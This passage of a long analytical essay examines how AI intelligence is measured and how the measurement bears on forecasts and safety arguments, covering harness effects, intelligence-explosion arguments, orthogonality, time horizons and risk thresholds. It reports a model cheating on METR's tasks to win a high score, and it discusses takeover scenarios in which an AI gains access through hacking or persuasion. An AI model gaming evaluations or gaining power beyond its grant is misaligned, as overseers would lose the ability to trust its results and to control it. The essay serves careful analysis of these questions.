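A model's score can also depend on its harness, the software that presents the task to the model, passes on its actions and manages what it can still see of earlier steps. ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, requires a player to work out what to do in an unfamiliar environment. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on it with two different harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, at its maximum reasoning effort (EconoTimes, 2026). It scored 99.9% with a provider-specific adapter, which Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've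 entered the AGI era* describes as unavailable to rival developers.

The right score depends on the question. The standard harness is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all use it. The adapter better shows what Astra can do with software designed for it, and Astra's success with the adapter is evidence that the standard harness was hiding some of its competence. Millière and Rathkopf warn evaluators not to overlook side conditions of this kind. But the gap of 37 percentage points also means that the score measures a model and its harness together, so even one entry in a capability profile may not describe a model alone.

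With the better harness, Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did on average, but the foundation did not accept this as proof of general intelligence because the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules. Models have done worse on other tests of learning. In July 2026, before Astra's release, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether models improve with repeated attempts at a complex board game. It found that they learned poorly from experience.

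Newer models are still uneven. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second in November 2026. But Astra leads on agentic scientific research, building interactive 3D scenes, and robotics, where it scores 79 points to Fable's 75. Fable leads on factual knowledge and physics reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning a system that is extremely capable overall but has conspicuous gaps.

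OpenAI also claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which another model had stepped in. Excluding those tasks could have widened or narrowed the gap.

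### The case for profiles

In his widely read essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions rather than a single scale, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. One of his examples is a squirrel that remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. He thought machines would also have their own mixtures of strengths and weaknesses.

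The premise is well supported, but the conclusion does not follow. System C in the first example is worse than A and B on all three dimensions, so we can call it less capable without combining the scores. Likewise, a machine that was better than people at every listed task would be more capable than people at those tasks, however many dimensions the list had. Kelly's argument does show that a machine could be far ahead of people on most dimensions and behind on a few, and no neutral fact would then determine its overall rank.

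Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin give a practical reason for preferring profiles, which is that models differ in ways that affect how much supervision they need. Model A may be more accurate than model B but worse at judging how likely it is to be right, or more fluent but easier for a user to mislead. When Claude Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis index, its hallucination rate was 50%, 14 points higher than its predecessor's. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. A lawyer checking citations might reasonably prefer a model with a lower index score that guesses less often.

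José Hernández-Orallo, who helped develop the C-test, and his colleagues proposed a middle way in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). They measure how capable a system is and, separately, how general it is. A fully general system in their sense succeeds at every kind of task up to some level of difficulty and fails above it. Suppose a test has ten levels of difficulty with ten tasks at each. One system solves everything in the first five levels and nothing beyond. Another solves half the tasks at every level because it is excellent at chess and logic but cannot do anything else. Both solve 50 tasks out of 100, so they have the same capability, but the first is much more general.

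This has an advantage over the general factor because it can describe one system without comparing it with a population. It also shows that a system can be general without being powerful. Its weak point is that it depends on how difficulty is measured, which Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues acknowledge is important. Burden's machine, which multiplies six-digit numbers but misjudges cups, will seem to lack generality if difficulty is based on what is hard for humans, but it might seem quite general if difficulty is based on what is hard for machines.

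Profiles also require someone to choose which abilities to list, and leaving one out is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. Each entry is also an average over many tasks. Burden points out that tasks can be combined, for example by asking for the solution to an equation as a poem in Latin, and that the number of tests needed for a given coverage rises exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten abilities with five levels each give nearly ten million combinations. No evaluator can test them all, so every usable profile leaves out most of the detail, as a single number does.

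### What a rough number can predict

The best reason to keep a single number is that it often predicts a model's results on tests it hasn't yet taken. If one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in a typical benchmark, knowing a model's position on that factor halves the usual error in predicting its score, because the error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variance. For human tests, where one factor accounts for 45% of the variance, the error falls by only about a quarter.

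The same assumptions give the probability that the model with the higher factor score will win on a particular test. If the rest of the variation is normally distributed and independent, a model that is ahead by one standard deviation of the factor will win about 89% of the time. With a lead of a tenth of a standard deviation, it will win about 55% of the time. This helps explain why nobody doubts that Astra is more capable than GPT-4, while whether Astra outperforms Fable 5.1 depends on the test.

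A strong factor also weakens Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that every set of weights has an equally plausible rival that gives a very different result. If ten benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.75, an index that averages five of them will correlate at about 0.94 with an index that averages the other five. Most reasonable weightings will therefore rank a large collection of language models in broadly the same order. Their claim is much more convincing for models that have nearly equal scores and for systems that are very different from one another, such as a language model and a dolphin.

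There is some evidence that the Epoch index predicts results beyond the tests that go into it. At the index's launch, a five-point rise corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, a separate measure of the length of tasks a model can complete. Progress on both measures also sped up in 2024, though by different amounts. The best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April, while the time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October.

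These predictions depend on the population they come from. Deep Blue's chess results, for example, would have been a very poor guide to its ability in law or medicine. A number that works well for general-purpose language models may fail in the same way for a system trained for a single purpose.

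## What forecasts and safety arguments need from the word intelligence

Many forecasts about AI treat intelligence as a quantity that could suddenly grow. The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known argument for this in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

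Good's definition doesn't need to measure intelligence on a single scale, because his machine beats people at every intellectual activity. The rest of his argument uses only one of those activities, designing machines. Later versions of the argument need the word "intelligence" to mean more than this, and arguments about danger need it to mean more still.

### Three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides it into three premises:

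1. There will be an AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be an AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be a superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and assumes that no disaster or deliberate decision gets in the way.

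For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He sets aside objections such as Ned Block's by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. If machines produce apparently superintelligent results, they will transform the world whether or not they are truly intelligent. A behavioural measure is therefore reasonable for a forecast, even if Block is right about what "intelligence" means.

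The second premise depends on how people build the first such AI. A programmer who used a learning algorithm to create one can probably improve the algorithm. But making a brain simulation more accurate only brings it closer to an ordinary brain.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, a hundred generations multiply intelligence by nearly 14,000. But if a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then to 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point.

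This premise needs a scalar measure of intelligence, and the percentages are meaningful only if that measure has a true zero and equal units. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the same hundred generations add only 4.1 points. He therefore limits the argument to scales that fit people's intuitions about intelligence. The argument then depends on people judging intuitively how much more intelligent a person is than a mouse, which is difficult.

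### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers also restates the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. This version uses two capacities: G, which helps a system create other systems with more G, and H, which people care about and which rises with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people can build systems with more G than they have themselves, G will explode, and H with it.

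This version removes the need for general intelligence. A program that could not recognize a face or follow a conversation could start the process if it were good enough at designing its successor. Chess ability would not start it, because playing chess well does not help a machine build a better chess player.

The difficulty is now the link between G and H. Chalmers thinks scientific ability is more likely than happiness to rise with design ability. He points out that the link has to hold for only one type of system, and that correlations found in people may not hold in machines. Language models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, which is some evidence for a link, but this may be because developers have been improving many abilities at once. A machine that redesigned itself only to be better at programming might not improve much at other things.

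Arguments about danger add further steps, and each step needs something different.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A machine matches people at designing AI | A comparison of ability at AI research |
| Each machine designs a better one | A way to compare successive gains in that ability |
| Other abilities rise too | Correlations between abilities |
| The result is far beyond human intelligence | A scalar measure with meaningful intervals, or superiority at every relevant task |
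| People cannot control the machine | Power over the world |
| The machine acts against human interests | Facts about its goals |

### Returns on reinvestment

Even if a machine can improve its successor, the improvements may get smaller. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much further improvement follows when a system uses its abilities to improve those abilities. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led to k new ones on average. If one unit of improvement in an AI similarly makes k further units possible, the total stays below 2 units when k is 0.5, and below 10 when k is 0.9. When k is above 1, the total keeps growing until something reduces k.

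Yudkowsky describes three positions. On the first, k is below 1 because most search problems become exponentially harder. If useful results rise with the logarithm of effort, raising effort from a thousand units to a million only doubles them. On the second, k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth. On the third, which he defends, k is far above 1 for an AI that can quickly rewrite its software or obtain more hardware.

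He attributes the second position roughly to Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson has not confirmed the description. The argument is that economic growth already comes from intelligent agents reinvesting what they discover and has stayed roughly exponential, and that one AI would contribute very little compared with an economy of billions of people. Hanson still expected the world economy to double in somewhere between a month and a year, but he did not expect one machine to advance far beyond everyone else. The two men argued over this at length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

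Yudkowsky replies that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could. He also argues that gains in cognition did not require exponentially more evolution, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is at best indirect evidence about AI, because natural selection did not depend on the intelligence of the animals it was improving.

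The speed of growth depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on the size of the return. The Chicago reactor, with a k of 1.0006, doubled its output every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. With the same k and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that AI growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time for each feedback cycle rapidly approaches zero. If a generation of AI always takes at least a month to train and test, there can be no more than twelve generations a year, however good the designers become.

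*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes both factors in a model of a whole research organization rather than a single machine, and people can still do much of the work. The model includes the gain in research productivity from better AI, the delay before that gain takes effect, and the rate at which further progress becomes harder. None of these quantities is general intelligence, and researchers could try to estimate each from records of research.

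### Are the growth assumptions justified?

The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the assumption of rapid and sustained growth instead. He thinks such an extraordinary claim requires very strong evidence, and gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

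- Good ideas become harder to find. Computer chips continued to improve at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put in far more research, as research productivity fell by a factor of 18.
- One slow part can hold up the whole process. If nine tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the process is only ten times faster.
- Physical limits intervene. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
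- Performance has risen much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

The last reason depends on a choice of scale, just as Chalmers's argument does. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so when a player's rating rises steadily, the odds rise exponentially. The odds therefore meet Thorstad's challenge to produce a measure that rises exponentially, but nobody has shown that they measure intelligence better than rating points do. This reply also doesn't cover the other tasks on his list.

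Thorstad's first three reasons do not have this weakness, because they concern research effort, time and physical materials. He argues that machines would also face the shortage of good ideas, because the shortage comes from the problem, not the researcher. He is right, but a large enough increase in the number and speed of machine researchers could still outpace the growing difficulty.

Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would not have. But many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could avoid the problem by speaking only of design ability, as in his restated argument, but the Turing example would then be weak evidence. It isn't clear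 that Turing's machines could design anything, and the example comes from the early years of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available.

Bostrom's version of the argument relies most heavily on treating intelligence as a single quantity. In it, intelligence grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. (He calls design effort "optimization power", but he does not mean the improbability of an outcome in bits.) In one of his examples, each gain in intelligence makes the next gain easier, and intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom defends the falling recalcitrance by supposing that computers have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort rose greatly and that capacity is not intelligence,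 so the history suggests rising recalcitrance.

A more recent dispute is whether AI researchers would run out of computing power for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats AI research as having two inputs, cognitive labour and computing power. If extra labour can replace computing power, better AI could keep improving itself as long as it also outpaced the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If each input is of little use without the other, this self-improvement stalls.

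How much extra labour raises research output depends on how labour combines with computing power. Suppose output is the harmonic mean of the two, and both start at 1. If labour grows without limit and computing power stays at 1, output never quite doubles. If output is the geometric mean instead, a millionfold increase in labour raises it a thousandfold. Forecasters who agree about how capable AI researchers will be can therefore make very different predictions about what those researchers will achieve.

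*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) collects the sceptics' strongest results. Systems that train on their own output without outside information tend to get worse. Computing power may limit growth, and current systems lack "research taste", the ability to choose problems worth working on. But the survey adds that none of these results limits what people can achieve by directing AI that improves itself within bounds, and that leading AI companies arguably do this already. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety within a short time.

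Thorstad's own example of a bottleneck is compatible with this view. A tenfold speedup in research would fall far short of an explosion, but it would still produce a decade of progress in a year.

### Two senses of intelligence

A fast-growing AI is dangerous only if it has harmful goals. The usual argument that it could have such goals is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence's only final goal might be to make paperclips.

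Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for human extinction by AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. They summarize it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

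They think the first premise is about general intelligence, the kind people have, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If so, both premises may be true, but the conclusion does not follow.

Müller and Cannon think that using one sense of intelligence throughout doesn't help the argument. If both premises concern general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and an AI with more of the same intelligence should be able to do so too. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. A chess program may be superhuman at chess, but it represents nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realize that electricity, money or its opponent's psychology could help it win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could consider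 these things would not also consider whether winning was worthwhile.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. The program can supposedly think that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or by killing everyone, but it can't think that winning by better play is more honourable, that stabbing people hurts them and should be avoided, or that some things matter more than Go. They see no principled way to separate the thoughts it can have from those it can't.

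The best answer is that nobody needs to draw it. AlphaGo+++ could have all of these thoughts and still make the same choices. To bribe an opponent successfully, it would have to predict whether she would find the bribe dishonourable, just as a fraudster needs to understand honesty well. Yudkowsky makes the same point by describing how to build such an agent. Suppose a system can work out how many paperclips would result from each available action. If its makers connect it to machinery that always carries out the action with the highest number, they have a paperclip maker, and the more accurate its predictions, the more capable it is. It could consider adopting another goal, but it would reject the change because the new goal would lead to fewer paperclips.

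This answer uses "intelligence" in both premises to mean skill at predicting consequences and choosing effective actions across many environments. Legg and Hutter's definition is of this kind. Müller and Cannon cite it as an example of instrumental intelligence, but it covers far more environments than a chessboard.

They do consider that an AI might recognize what is right and not be moved by it. They reply that this claim would need its own argument, since philosophers such as Kant have held that moral insight brings moral motivation. A follower of Kant could therefore say that the paperclip maker has no real moral insight, but the machine would be no less dangerous if that were true.

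The answer shows only that such an agent is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend this modest claim and then rely on a stronger one about how likely hostile AI is. That is a fair criticism of the argument. How likely an AI is to have harmful goals depends on how people train it, and no definition of intelligence can settle that. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage.

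### Power

The claim that AI would be out of human control is about power as much as intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose reasoning directly about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people did thousands of years ago but far more power, mostly because of tools, knowledge and institutions. They conclude that the important task is to prevent AI systems from gaining too much power, however intelligent the systems are.

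This makes the argument easier to examine. People who disagree about how intelligent a system is can still check whether it can move money, run code on other computers or operate laboratory equipment. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to companies that make them to order, and uses the products to build tiny factories. Besides superhuman skill in biology, the AI needs access to email, a way to pay and companies that fill the order without asking many questions, and each of these needs gives people a chance to stop it.

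However, power depends partly on ability. A system that is very good at hacking or persuasion may obtain access that nobody meant to give it. The case of the village idiot with a bank password showed how hard it is to separate power from ability in a measure of optimization, and the same difficulty arises here, except that ability is now the source of the access. Limits on a system's access work only if the system can't get round them, and testing whether it can means measuring particular abilities.

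Some arguments for extinction risk already work this way. Thorstad discusses one by Joe Carlsmith, which doesn't rely on an intelligence explosion and lists abilities such as hacking, making money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad welcomes the change but thinks it leaves more to prove. If AI improves slowly, competitors and governments have time to react. Proponents also have to show how these abilities would lead to human extinction rather than just a financial disaster or a misfired weapon.

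### Time horizons

Forecasters still need something to measure. One of the most widely used substitutes for intelligence is the time horizon, which METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates as follows:

1. Skilled people carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. A model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed.
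4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people one hour, 50% of those that take four hours and 20% of those that take sixteen. Its time horizon is four hours, because it succeeds at half the tasks that take people that long. The model itself may finish them in minutes.

Human working time gives very different tasks a common unit. It also has a real zero, so it makes sense to say that a horizon has doubled, but not that a score on an index such as Epoch's has. The unit is human, but it has a justification, because people often use the measure to estimate how much human work AI could take over. Like other human scales of difficulty, it is less suitable for measuring how difficult tasks are for machines.

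The horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, ranged from 11.3 hours when attempts in which the model cheated were scored as failures to over 270 hours when they were scored as successes. The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one, or more than four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

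Which figure is right depends on what it is used for. Someone who wants to delegate a week of programming to a model will count a fake solution as a failure. The same attempt may be evidence of an important ability to someone worried about losing control of AI, because the model found a way to get a high score that the testers hadn't intended. Shortcuts that break the rules also count as intelligent under Yudkowsky's definition. Measuring a time horizon therefore still requires deciding whose goal determines success.

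The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, combines evidence from time horizons, coding uplift and the revenue of AI companies. Time horizons indicate what a model can do in tests, coding uplift indicates how much AI speeds up programmers' real work, and revenue indicates what customers will pay for.

Each of the three can mislead on its own. If programming takes up 40% of an AI researcher's time and becomes instantaneous, the research as a whole is only 1.67 times faster. This is a small example of Thorstad's bottleneck. Revenue may rise because a company has found more customers for the same model. When all three rise together, a forecast of faster AI research is more credible, and it doesn't depend on any definition of intelligence. But the three are not fully independent, because a more capable model is likely to raise all of them.

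### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI companies' safety rules mostly avoid a single measure too. They set thresholds for particular kinds of harm and strengthen precautions when a model crosses one. In September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version of the framework illustrates this level with a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, so a model could qualify without being good at law or medicine.

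Anthropic sets separate thresholds even within one field. It found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. The company uses this finding to decide which precautions to take. Combining it with the model's scores in mathematics or writing would make it less useful.

These thresholds form a capability profile without weights, so a danger that nobody has listed has no threshold. Abilities that are each below their thresholds may also be dangerous in combination, for example if a model is fairly good at both hacking and persuading people to reveal their passwords.

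The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it gives developers of such models extra duties. The number of operations is easy to check, and developers can estimate it before training. That is a considerable advantage over a test of dangerous abilities, which requires a finished model.

Computing power is only a proxy for ability, however. If a developer needs 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and then finds a method twice as efficient, the next model can reach the same ability with 0.8 × 10²⁵ and fall below the threshold. The law partly allows for this. Developers can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below it or change the threshold.

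Regulators can use a compute threshold to identify the models that deserve a closer look, then test what those models can do in each domain. Neither step requires them to decide how intelligent a model is. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues for shifting attention away from limiting intelligence.

### What a measure of order would add

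Forecasts and safety arguments have made little use of the measures of intelligence based on order. Yudkowsky could have used optimization power, but he says his definition of intelligence may not suit the study of an intelligence explosion, because the size of the target a system hits does not correspond closely to most of what historians can observe. He prefers to start with a rough description of intelligence as the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that can play chess, invent guns and work out gravity. He adds that it hardly matters whether anyone calls something intelligent if it can build a Dyson sphere.

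A forecast needs a series of past measurements that people can extend, and a way to connect those measurements with events they care about. Optimization power currently provides neither. Suppose the best AI systems scored 20 bits one year and 30 the next. Extending the trend gives 40 bits in the third, but we could not tell from that figure whether the next system could design a drug or run a company, because a system can score ten million bits by printing a long string of zeros. The baseline would also change each year, as existing software became part of what would happen without the new system.

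Landauer's principle sets a physical limit on computers that work by erasing bits. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of power at 300 kelvin can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second. This limit doesn't show what a machine could accomplish with that many erasures.

The best-known prediction from a related measure is that an intelligence explosion is impossible. It follows from Matt Mahoney's 2010 proposal to define self-improvement as an increase in the Kolmogorov complexity of an isolated system. If a program runs without input or randomness, anyone can describe its state after *t* steps by giving the original program and *t*. Writing down *t* takes about log₂ *t* bits, so a trillion steps can add only about 40 bits of complexity, apart from a small constant.

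The proof is sound, but Yudkowsky objects that it applies to real machines only if they have to increase their complexity to do impressive things. They don't have to, since a short program can learn to play excellent chess by playing against itself for long enough, and its description hardly gets longer. AI systems are not isolated either, since they can take in data and run experiments. The case shows why a forecast shouldn't be derived from a definition without first checking that the defined quantity tracks the abilities being forecast.

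Information theory may prove more useful for the narrower problem of explaining research taste. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a proposal that counts a task as interesting if working on it is likely to lead to shorter descriptions of what is already known, as Newton's laws did for the motions of the planets. If researchers could turn this into a test, they could track one of the abilities that sceptics say AI lacks.

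Djordjevic's measure of useful structure could also contribute if it passed the tests he proposes. So far, the other measures of order have produced scores for existing systems, such as GPT-5, but no predictions of what AI will be able to do by a given date.
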